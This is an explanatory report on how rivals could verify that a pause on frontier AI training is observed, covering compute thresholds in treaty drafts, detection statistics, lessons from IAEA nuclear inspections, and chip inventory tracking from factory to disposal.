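# Verifying that a pause on frontier AI training is being observed

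## What a pause on frontier training forbids

A pause on frontier AI training is a promise, law or treaty under which developers stop frontier training runs, meaning runs large enough to produce a model that matches or exceeds the best in existence. They usually go on selling access to the models they already have. Rivals have little reason to take each other's word that they have stopped, since one that continued in secret could take the lead. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) quotes a June 2026 post in which the AI company Anthropic wrote that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos." A pause between rivals therefore needs verification. The side that demands evidence (the verifier) has to learn enough about the side that owns the chips (the inspected party) to believe that no frontier training run is under way.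 How much the verifier has to learn depends on how the parties wrote the rule.

### Training, inference and the chips that do both

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets the weights by repeatedly showing the model an example, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. Inference means running the finished model to give a user a reply, which leaves the weights unchanged.

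Training a model and running it (inference) both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, so the same hardware can do either. AI chips are data-center processors built for this work, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Google's first TPU, announced in 2016, did inference. Since the second version, a year later, Google has used TPUs for both training and serving users, according to *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for an international halt, notes in its *Summary* of work on verification that most chips that run AI can also train it. The type of chip in a building therefore doesn't prove an owner's claim to be doing only inference.

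Training differs from inference in how the chips work together. Training proceeds in steps, and after each one all the GPUs must exchange their results before any of them can continue, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. Tens of thousands of chips must therefore be linked into a group, called a cluster, that works like one machine. Inference consists of separate requests, and a much smaller group of chips can handle each one.

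The size of a training run is its total FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, which can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. William Fithian, a statistician at UC Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained its GPT-6 Astra model for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. If those chips were no faster than H100s and ran at half their top speed in the quicker 8-bit number format, the run took roughly 1.0 to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Faster chips would raise this estimate.

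### The calls for a pause, 2023 to 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and executives signed it. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" but did not specify how to verify it. Critics objected that a pause would give an advantage to anyone who kept training. Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) set out a moratorium in treaty form, using principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

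In 2026 people inside the AI companies revived the idea. In June a post by Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause dangerous AI work. A sceptical commentary from a Chinese university centre, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days before. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories accept that no single lab can realistically stop alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They asked the US government to back an international effort to build the means for a stop or a pause, because the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted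 in Fortune, 2026). They did not ask for the stop or pause itself, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* observes. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reported that his proposals included independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic accepted at once and OpenAI soon after, and ways to make sure that Chinese developers comply too.

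Neither the American nor the Chinese government has taken this up. President Trump dismissed the risks, and said that existing law already bars companies from making dangerous technologies and that the United States must keep improving its AI to stay ahead of China. Over the summer, his administration made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks and made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, but these measures restricted who could use finished models, not what companies could train. There is less evidence about Beijing's position, but Nautilus reports that the Chinese government has also refused to slow AI through regulation.

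### How the form of the pause sets the burden of proof

The lightest form of pause is one a company imposes on itself. OpenAI paused the training of new models in the summer of 2026 and then resumed. Anthropic had promised since 2023 to halt work that might be dangerous, but loosened the pledge in 2026 so that it no longer applies when the company lacks a significant lead over a competitor. Because the company chooses the scope of such a pause, an outsider has to find out what it covers before checking whether the company is observing it.

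Companies could also pause together. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that all frontier developers suspend certain research and development whenever one of them discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities, and resume once they have analysed the discovery and taken precautions. Verifying this would mean checking that every developer stops the suspended work and that none conceals a test result that should have triggered a pause.

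A treaty would more likely use a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a rule applies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that drafters can state it as total FLOP or as processing speed, in FLOP per second. A limit on speed applies to equipment, which an inspector can count on the day of a visit, but verifying a limit on total FLOP requires a record of the whole period, because operations accumulate over weeks and possibly across several sites.

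The reason to limit computing is that developers can estimate how much a training run will use before it starts, although computing is a poorer measure of danger than what a model can do. *AI breakout time*, an essay on enforcing a pause, lists a freeze on capabilities among the options, with each company held at its present level or with laggards free to catch up. But nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a capability test would come only after the training that the rule was supposed to prevent.

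If a pause bans all new training, the verifier doesn't have to measure the size of each run. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as a stopgap, that the US government require AI companies to use their computing only for inference for outside customers and leave the rest idle. Any update to a model's weights, whatever its size, would then break the rule. The verifier would still have to account for every chip-hour.

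The most drastic proposal, published by more than two dozen researchers in October 2026, is a "hardwired" pause of perhaps ten years. Factories would stop making training-capable chips and make only inference chips, designed to be unsuited to training new frontier models. Much of the evidence of compliance would then come from a few factories and their suppliers. Members of the group write in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that the existing training-capable chips would be phased out as the new ones arrive, and until then someone would have to monitor them. A blunter bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would outlaw the construction of additional AI computing power in the United States, according to a critical article in the Washington Free Beacon, *The Perils of Pausing AI*. Building sites are easy to inspect, but if that description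 is right, companies could still train in the data centers they already have, so compliance with the bill would be poor evidence of a training pause.

### The thresholds in MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) contains the most detailed text on compute thresholds. It sets three FLOP limits and one hardware limit. Under the hardware limit, any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, must be in a facility declared to the treaty body. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed need 7.3 days to reach the lowest FLOP limit and two years to reach the highest. The other times in the table follow from the same rate.

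| Limit | What the draft requires | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Runs above it need advance approval and are open to monitoring | 7.3 days | 17 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | No further training of an existing model above it | 73 days | 2.8 hours |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | No training run of any kind above it | 2 years | 28 hours |

The drafters tolerate small undeclared clusters because, as the column for 16 chips shows, a cheat would need a very long time to break a limit with one. But the last column shows that a declared data center with 10,000 chips could serve customers lawfully all year and still break the highest limit in little more than a day. If the rule forbade only runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the Astra scale, the same site would need more than three years to break it, and a site ten times as large would need about four months. The limit in the treaty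 therefore determines whether the verifier has to detect a day of unaccounted-for computing or several months of it.

Scher and colleagues deliberately set their ceiling below the frontier because better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times what the draft would allow. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds that treaty proposals generally call for lower thresholds than those in existing laws, with revisions expected later. Miotti and Wasil would have the parties meet at least once a year to revise them. The technical body in Scher and colleagues' draft could authorize runs above the ceiling for uses that it deems safe, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles, so a very large run is not by itself proof of a violation.

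### Cases near the line

A pause most clearly forbids pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general patterns from a huge dataset. All the treaty proposals aim to stop it at frontier scale. It is also relatively conspicuous, because thousands of chips exchange data constantly for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) focuses on pre-training because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for risk, but warns that future agreements may also have to cover inference and later stages of training.

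Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model with a smaller dataset, for instance to make it better at legal work. The chips perform the same operations as in pre-training, and only the amount of computation separates permitted training from forbidden training. The MIRI draft treats any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training, subject to the 10²³ FLOP limit, so a company could not resume an old pre-training run by renaming it. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of them have public weights, which no treaty can recall. I think any per-run limit leaves a gap. A hundred runs just under 10²² FLOP, each exempt from approval, would add nearly 10²⁴ FLOP of training to one model. The draft leaves much detail to annexes, and an annex would have to require adding up successive runs on the same weights.

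Reinforcement learning is harder to classify. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training then adjusts the weights to favor what scored well. The attempts, called rollouts, are technically inference. The MIRI draft includes reinforcement learning and iterative self-play in its definition of a training run, so rollouts presumably count toward the total. But a party could generate them at one site, update the weights at another, and present the first site as an ordinary inference service. AI Futures Project raises a commercial version of this, in which an outside firm buys access to the model, produces the rollouts and sends back the graded results. Rollouts differ from ordinary inference in that their outputs return to a training process, and the evidence of that may not be at the site that generated them.

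During the pause, a permitted model can write synthetic data, meaning text for a later model to learn from. This changes no weights, so a FLOP limit on training does not cover it. Even the 100% inference rule restricts it poorly, and AI Futures Project lists stockpiling data for later use among that rule's biggest pitfalls. As a partial remedy, it proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data and not to train on customer data or on anything else they keep from serving customers. To check such a promise, a verifier would need to know who received the text and what they did with it, and would have to rely on auditors inside the company and on staff willing to talk.

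The proposals differ on small research runs. The 100% inference rule forbids them. The MIRI draft lets anyone train below 10²² FLOP without approval, but a separate article restricts research that would sharply reduce the computing needed for advanced systems, so a run below the threshold can still be prohibited because of its purpose. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit the code, the data and a FLOP estimate beforehand, use only approved techniques, and get written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The hardwired plan concedes that a small run on a single computer may be impossible to detect. It treats this as tolerable as long as advancing the frontier takes hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, which could change if training methods come to need less computing.

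Safety research is hard to classify because an experiment that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable, and the company knows far more than a regulator about whether it will. For a later stage, when some training resumes, AI Futures Project proposes avoiding this question by making companies publish the results and most of the code from research done with computing set aside for safety. A company that used this computing for capabilities work would then have to share that work with its competitors.

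## What it takes to show that no prohibited training took place

A verifier can prove that a rival has broken a pause with one good piece of evidence, such as training logs from an engineer or a chip whose memory holds part of an undeclared model. This holds however many other sites went uninspected. Proving that the rival has kept the pause is harder, because a search finds nothing whether the rival is honest or has hidden its training successfully. The verifier has to learn how much computing capacity the rival owns and then check what all of it was used for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a monitoring system on this principle. The inspected party shows that it did no prohibited run partly by proving which runs it did do, since a chip-hour used for a permitted job can't also have been used for a secret one.

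### Dividing the claim into parts

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the claim that no prohibited training took place into four statements that a verifier can check separately. The inspected party first declares its large clusters and what it did with them. It has complied if it did the declared work as described, that work was within the rules, the declared clusters did no other large jobs, and it has no undeclared large clusters. An undeclared cluster could stand alone or sit inside a data center that the verifier already knows about. "Large" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months, so the method isn't designed to catch small experiments.

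Koopmanschap and Barten focus instead on the chips. Chips in monitored facilities must not escape from control, which means being used for a violation. New chips must go from the factory into monitored facilities, or the party has made an uncontrolled acquisition. The verifier must also find hidden capacity, which consists of existing chips outside the monitored facilities.

| What the verifier must establish | Baker and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten |
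|---|---|---|
| The party did the declared work as described | Declared uses are accurate | No escape from control |
| The declared work was within the rules | Declared uses are compliant | No escape from control |
| Known clusters did no other large jobs | No undeclared use of known clusters | No escape from control |
| No existing chips sit outside monitoring | No hidden clusters | No hidden capacity |
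| No new chips slip past monitoring | No hidden clusters | No uncontrolled acquisition |

Baker and colleagues make finer distinctions inside the known sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten make them outside. Inside a site, detecting a false description of a job takes different evidence from detecting an omitted job. A verifier can test a description by recomputation (rerunning a sample of the recorded work), but a job that the operator left off the list will only show up as chip-time that the list doesn't explain. Outside the known sites, it matters whether hidden chips are old or new. If the verifier can follow every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock can't grow after the pause begins, so the search for hidden chips is mostly a task for the start of the pause.

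If a company has switched its chips off, the verifier only has to confirm that they are off, and doesn't need to know anything about models or data. But if the chips are still serving customers, someone has to check what they are running. Hidden clusters are a problem in both cases. Baker and colleagues point out that even a cap on how many chips a party may own, regardless of how it uses them, would require searching for undeclared chips.

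A cheat needs only one gap and will look for the widest, so the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at the weakest part of the system. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the weakest part to be the search for hidden capacity, especially if the parties set a low limit, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. A patient cheat might also combine gaps, using some unrecorded time on declared clusters and some on a hidden one, with each amount too small to attract attention. Baker and colleagues suggest guarding against this by checking each part against a stricter limit than the overall rule sets, for example half the overall limit.

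### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that before any checks the verifier thinks there is a probability p that the rival is cheating. The checks would catch a cheat with probability d, and for the moment assume that they never accuse an innocent party. A clean result can come about in two ways. Either the rival cheats and gets away with it, which has probability p(1 − d), or the rival is honest, which has probability 1 − p. The probability of cheating after a clean result is therefore

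p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Chance of catching a cheat (d) | Remaining suspicion, from 20% | Remaining suspicion, from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 33% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 0.25% | 1.0% |

The initial probability of cheating, p, is a political judgment that no inspection can supply, and rivals negotiating a pause because they distrust each other may well start with a high number. Baker and colleagues mention that a verifier might settle for being 90% sure that no cheating took place. A government that starts with a 20% suspicion reaches that level if checks that catch 56% of cheats find nothing. One that starts at 50% needs checks that catch 89%, so the same inspection report could satisfy one government and leave another unconvinced.

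The formula also shows how one weak part of a verification system limits how far suspicion can fall. If monitoring catches 99% of attempts to misuse known clusters, but the search for hidden ones succeeds only half the time, a sensible cheat will build a hidden cluster. Then d is 50%, and a suspicion of 20% falls only to 11%. More cameras in the known data centers would not lower it further, but adding a second, independent way of finding hidden sites that also works half the time would catch 75% of cheats and lower the suspicion to 5.9%. The 75% figure holds only if the two methods are independent. Satellite photographs taken on two different days are not, because both will miss a cluster in a building that looks like a warehouse.

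Nobody can examine every chip or every job, so much of the checking has to be by random sample. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, uses this formula for the number of items to examine:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items on the list, D is the number of defective items, and β is the chance of missing every defective item that the inspectors are willing to accept. If 1,000 chips on a list of 100,000 took part in a violation, a 95% chance of drawing at least one of them means that β is 0.05 and n, the sample size, is 300. For a list of a million chips with 1% involved, n is still 300. A smaller share of involved chips requires a larger sample, about 3,000 chips at 0.1%.

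For sampling to work, examining a chip that was used for prohibited training must reveal that use, which is difficult when the chip keeps no record of its work. The list of chips must also be complete, because 300 draws from a list of declared chips provide no evidence about undeclared ones.

### A reference run

How much missing capacity matters depends on how much a cheat would need for a prohibited run. One example is a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about the scale of GPT-6 Astra on the estimate in the previous section. An H100's top speed is roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips in a large run spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so we assume they reach 40% of that speed. The run then takes 2.5 × 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 29 million H100-days.

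| H100-equivalents that escape the account | Time to finish the reference run |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 7.9 years |
| 100,000 | 9.5 months |
| 320,000 | 90 days |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days |

The amount of missing compute that matters depends on how long the pause lasts. To finish the run in time, a cheat needs about 79,000 missing H100-equivalents in a one-year pause, 26,000 in a three-year pause and 8,000 in a ten-year pause. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A site at the bottom of that range would be too small to finish the run in one year but large enough to finish it in ten.

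These figures rest on assumptions that favor the verifier. The previous section assumed training about 2.5 times as fast, using an 8-bit number format at half of peak speed. At that rate, 130,000 H100s finish the reference run in 90 days, and the limit for a one-year pause drops from 79,000 H100s to about 32,000. A verifier who has to plan for a competent opponent should use the lower numbers.

Ten million H100-equivalents provide 3.65 billion H100-days in a year. The reference run would take 0.8% of them, so an account of chip-time that balances to within 1% could miss the entire run. The IAEA faces the same problem at plants that process uranium or plutonium in bulk, where imperfect measurements always leave some material unaccounted for. Its glossary describes how a diverter could take material, record the loss accurately, and rely on the usual measurement error to explain it.

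Shavit calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. In the proposed system, each chip saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory at random moments, on average once every ten days. Finding one fingerprint from a prohibited run is enough to detect the violation. Larger runs leave fingerprints on more chips, so inspectors can sample fewer. For a 90% chance of detection among ten million chips, Shavit estimates that inspectors would need to examine 58 chips a year for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP and 2.4 million a year for a run the size of GPT-3 (2020, about 3 × 10²³ FLOP). For the reference run, spread over a year, the same formula gives roughly 300 chips, provided the rule bans all new training so that any fingerprint of it counts as evidence.

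That is a small number of inspections, but a limit at 10²⁵ FLOP would need far more, about 232,000 a year even with chips three times as fast as an H100. Shavit estimates that this would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. But the plan depends on hardware security features that many chips already sold lack. It would also have to exempt some chips at first, since a chip doing climate modeling has no weights to record and nobody has a reliable way to tell such work from training. The guarantee would cover only the chips that the inspected party agreed to have monitored.

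### What nuclear inspectors learned about completeness

Baker and colleagues based their four statements on the IAEA's distinction between correctness and completeness. A country's declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Until the early 1990s, the agency concentrated on nuclear material at declared sites. Iraq had signed an agreement to declare everything, but it left out a fertilizer plant at Al Qaim that was a major producer of refined uranium ore. The United States bombed the plant on the third night of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. According to Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, the Americans knew about the uranium and the IAEA did not. More careful work at the declared sites would not have uncovered the production at Al Qaim.

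South Africa, by contrast, cooperated. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the country's inventory was complete. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how a team visited every location it asked to see, including an air force target range in the Kalahari. The team studied operating records going back to the mid-1970s, although the rules required South Africa to keep only five years' worth, and compared the declared production of enriched uranium with the plant's electricity use. The uranium-235 accounts for both enrichment plants did not quite balance. The team thought poor bookkeeping might explain the discrepancies, because the operators had seen little financial value in depleted uranium and had not measured it carefully. It reported finding "no evidence" that the inventory was incomplete.

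Six months later, in March 1993, President de Klerk announced that South Africa had built and then destroyed seven nuclear devices. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), in *在南非的核查* ("Verification in South Africa"), write that the IAEA then enlarged its team, added nuclear weapons experts and widened the team's task to cover the former weapons program.

The 1992 conclusion was not exactly wrong. South Africa had declared a large stock of highly enriched uranium, and it had no duty to explain what the uranium had been for. But the inspectors had been asked about material, and an inventory of material shows little about what a country once did with it. Inspectors verifying a pause would face the same problem. They could count the chips in a building, find that the declaration is correct, and still not know what the chips were computing a month earlier. Kelley's advice to future inspectors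 begins with not destroying evidence before somebody has analysed it. South Africa had destroyed most records of the weapons themselves, which made that part of its history much harder to confirm. Data centers would similarly have to keep their logs from the first day of a pause, and preferably from before it.

The cases of Iraq, South Africa and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, as PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* explains. The protocol lets the IAEA ask more questions and inspect suspicious places. For a country that accepts it, the agency can eventually draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It does so after finding no indications of diversion of declared material, undeclared production at declared facilities, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. These categories closely match the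 split between known and hidden computing clusters. "No indications" describes the state of the evidence and does not claim certainty. South Africa waited until 2010 for this conclusion, 19 years after it signed its agreement with the agency, and a pause of a year or two would need an answer much sooner.

The IAEA works with a "significant quantity" of nuclear material rather than trying to account for every gram. This is the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, set at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. The IAEA also sets requirements for timely detection, based on how long a country would need to turn each material into bomb components: 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in spent fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors have to check more often on materials that a country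 could use more quickly.

For a pause, the 29 million H100-days of the reference run could serve as the significant quantity. The counterpart of conversion time is breakout time, the time a party would need to go from compliance to a finished prohibited run. A company with a million H100-equivalents in lawful use has a breakout time of about a month, so an annual audit might not discover the violation until long after the model was finished. The IAEA's distinction between abrupt and protracted diversion also applies, since a party could divert all its chips for a month or a small share of them for years. Frequent checks catch abrupt diversion, but detecting protracted diversion requires checking that the accounts add up over a long period.

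The parallel has limits. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous next year as now, but the verifier would have to keep lowering the figure of 29 million H100-days as training methods improve. Diverted plutonium is missing from the store, whereas chips used for a prohibited run are still in their racks and look the same as chips that stood idle. Enriched uranium leaves microscopic particles on walls and equipment, which inspectors can wipe up and analyse later, but a computation leaves a trace only if something recorded it. A developer can also copy a finished model's weights without anyone noticing, so an offer to delete an illegal model would give almost no reassurance.

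The IAEA mostly inspects countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while a pause on frontier training would have to bind the countries that lead in AI. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a system for checking reductions in the two countries' weapons material without revealing bomb designs to the inspectors. They declared it a success and, according to Kelley, never used it. AI companies would be just as anxious to protect their weights and code.

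### False alarms and blame

So far the checks have never accused an innocent party. Real ones do. If f is the chance of an alarm when the rival is honest, then the probability of cheating after an alarm is

pd / [pd + (1 − p)f]

The more checks come back clean, the more likely it is that a later alarm is false. Suppose the initial probability of cheating is 20%, and each round of checks has a 90% chance of catching a cheat and a 1% false alarm rate. An alarm in the first round raises the probability of cheating to 96%. If the first round is clean, the probability falls to 2.5%, and an alarm in the second round then raises it to 69%, or to 31% if the second round has a false alarm rate of 5%.

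Inspections would also produce many false alarms. Checking a hundred data centers once a month, with a 1% false alarm rate per check, would produce an average of 12 a year. The IAEA says it generally chooses a very small false alarm probability for its statistical tests, such as 1%. Inspectors can lower the rate by ignoring smaller discrepancies, but then they miss more real diversions. Even a physical trace may have an innocent explanation. In South Africa, inspectors unexpectedly found highly enriched uranium at a firing site and traced it to contamination in a workshop that had handled both natural and enriched uranium.

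A treaty therefore needs a way to respond to evidence that is suspicious but inconclusive. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe steps. The verifier could first ask for an explanation, preferably through a standing commission of experts from both sides. If this doesn't settle the matter, it could examine the suspicious site or group of employees more closely, then ask for access to information that would normally stay confidential, and in an extreme case demand that some or all of the clusters be switched off during the investigation. This would guarantee that no violation was continuing on declared chips, but it would cost the owner a great deal if the alarm was false. Baker and colleagues would also allow partial penalties, to stop a party from building up a serious violation out of many incidents that are each too ambiguous to punish. This seems hard to do fairly,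 since an honest party with old equipment and sloppy records would produce similar incidents.

Baker and colleagues, like Shavit, would treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence against the party that refused, much as an auditor treats missing accounts. Without such a rule, a party could avoid failing inspections by blocking the ones it expected to fail.

Once the verifier has established a violation, it still has to find out who is responsible. A customer may have rented chips under a false description, the cloud company may have known, or the government may have arranged it. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations on their own machines or territory, which they should be able to spot before a foreign inspector does. A government would then look innocent if it reported a company and complicit if it stayed silent. That presumption is sensible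 but hardly proof, because a government could report a small company to draw attention away from a larger project, or say nothing because its own regulator had missed the run.

A government can also spread a training run across several companies. If it made each of ten companies contribute a few chips, inspectors who audited only one company would find a much smaller share of chips used in the run and would need a correspondingly larger sample. Shavit proposes treating all owners as one and sampling from their combined stock. For international purposes, the inspected party is then the country, regardless of what the companies knew.

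### Deterring a party that has to stay hidden

A verifier doesn't necessarily need to catch every cheat, if the prospect of being caught keeps most of them honest. Shavit assumes that the inspected party is a "covert adversary", an idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Such a party would gladly break the rule if it could still appear to comply, but will not break it openly. Suppose that it gains G from an undetected run and loses L if the verifier catches it. Cheating pays only if (1 − d)G is greater than dL, so the checks deter it when

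d > G / (G + L)

If the gain from cheating equals the loss from being caught, any chance of detection above 50% is enough to deter it. If the loss is four times the gain, the chance needs to be only above 20%, and if the gain is nine times the loss, it must be above 90%. Deterring cheating is a different standard from showing that none took place. When checks with a 50% chance of detection find nothing, a suspicion of 20% falls only to 11%, but if the rival knows about the checks and fears the penalty, the initial suspicion should have been lower than 20%. The IAEA also counts deterrence among the purposes of its inspections, though it calls the effect essentially impossible to quantify.

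Cheating is easiest to deter when it has to be done slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that a hidden site with 320,000 H100s has a 10% chance of discovery each month, and a much less conspicuous site with 10,000 has a 2% chance. The large site would finish the reference run in three months, and the verifier would have a 27% chance of finding it by then. The small site would need about eight years, which would give the verifier an 85% chance. So a verifier who can't find small sites quickly still gains something by making large ones impossible, because each extra month is another chance for an employee to talk or an inspector to notice something.

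The argument weakens if G is large enough. A government that believes the first country to build a much more powerful model will dominate the others may consider sanctions minor by comparison, and then no realistic d will deter it. It might also plan to hide the run only until it is finished. Detection would be of little use by then, so d should be the chance of catching the run in time for the other side to respond.

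Honest parties also need a reason to stay honest. False alarms weaken that reason, because a party that expects to be punished anyway loses less by cheating. If a party would gain as much from undetected cheating as it would lose from punishment, a 10% chance of wrongly punishing an honest party raises the detection rate needed for deterrence from 50% to 55%. Even inspections that find nothing may not protect an honest party. Kelley, who took part in the inspections in Iraq, writes that by 2003 the country was cooperating extensively and the IAEA was able to document thoroughly that it had no nuclear program left, but the United States and its allies still invaded.

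## Accounting for every chip

Before a verifier can check what a rival's AI chips are doing, it has to know how many there are. A chip inventory works this out as a balance, the way a warehouse does:

expected stock = opening stock + chips received − chips passed on − chips retired

Suppose a company declares 500,000 H100s on the first day of a pause. Over the next year it receives 120,000, sells 20,000 and scraps 10,000, so inspectors should find 590,000, but they find 582,000. The missing 8,000 would need about ten years to finish the reference run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so in a one-year pause that gap alone is tolerable. But if ten companies have the same gap and the missing chips all end up in one place, those 80,000 chips could finish the run within the year.

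Chips are easier to account for than uranium powder because a verifier can count them as whole units instead of accepting a measurement error of 1%. If the count comes up short, the verifier can use serial number records to identify which chips are missing.

The figures can also balance and still be wrong. If a company leaves 50,000 chips off its opening declaration and keeps them in an undeclared building, both sides of the equation are 50,000 too low and still match. The verifier therefore needs figures for the opening stock and the deliveries from someone other than the inspected party, which in practice means the companies that made, packaged and shipped the chips.

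### From the factory to the scrapyard

The accounting starts with a baseline declaration when parties join the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to bring most existing capacity under monitoring. Owners would have to list each chip's model, serial number, building and rack. The verifier can then compare the list with the sales records of chip makers and server assemblers. Chips in transit on the day of the declaration also need an owner, or nobody will list them.

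The serial number has to belong to the chip, not the server, because technicians move chips between servers. The chips' models matter as much as their count. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling by the research institute Epoch AI, counts an Nvidia A100 from 2020 as about 0.3 H100-equivalents and a B200, from the generation after the H100, as about 2.5. An owner who moved 1,000 B200s elsewhere and put 1,000 A100s in their place would still have the right number of chips in the racks, but their total computing power would be lower by about 2,200 H100-equivalents.

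New chips should enter the account at the factory. A chip plant prints the processor on a silicon wafer, and a packaging plant then mounts it next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor from sitting idle. Packaging is a good stage to assign the serial number, because the processor isn't a usable AI chip until then. The records should include rejects, because a chip that fails the test for a flagship product may still compute. The memory makers' deliveries provide a separate count. An Nvidia H200 carries 141 GB, so 100,000 of them need 14.1 million GB. If the memory makers shipped enough for 110,000 chips and the packaging plant reported 100,000, the memory for the other 10,000 would have to be explained.

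Chips then change hands, often more than once. Nvidia sells many of its chips to companies that build them into servers, and it records the sale when those companies take delivery, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains. A registry should require both sender and receiver to confirm each transfer, so that a chip can't leave one list without appearing on another. Trade statistics already allow a crude check of this kind. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but customs data can't identify the chips or who has them.

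Installation also takes time. CoreWeave, a large company that rents out AI chips, needed about three months to get new hardware running in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. Chips waiting to be installed are easy to send elsewhere, so the account has to include chips in storage. Koopmanschap and Barten would by default refuse any transfer of chips out of the monitored system.

The last entry is failure and disposal, which seems to me the easiest one to abuse. Owners could report that 2% of the world's chips had broken in a year without it seeming strange, and 2% of the present stock is more than the reference run needs. So a report that a chip has failed shouldn't be enough to remove it from the account. The owner would have to return the chip to the maker or destroy it in front of a witness who reads the serial number.

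### The companies that every chip passes through

This much record-keeping is conceivable for AI chips, unlike most products, because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and dominates CoWoS, the packaging method that leading AI chips use. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the most advanced high-bandwidth memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that monitoring production is feasible, and that halting it would also be feasible if tracking failed.

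The packaging plant is a better place to count AI chips than the wafer plant. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory by value in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. An inspector at the packaging plant would therefore mostly see AI chips, rather than the phone and computer chips that make up most of what the wafer plant produces.

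A party could try to evade chip accounting by building a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory capable of making frontier AI chips is too large and complex to hide today. If the compute threshold fell far enough for simpler chips to matter, a secret factory would become more realistic, but it would still be bigger and easier to find than the data center it supplied.

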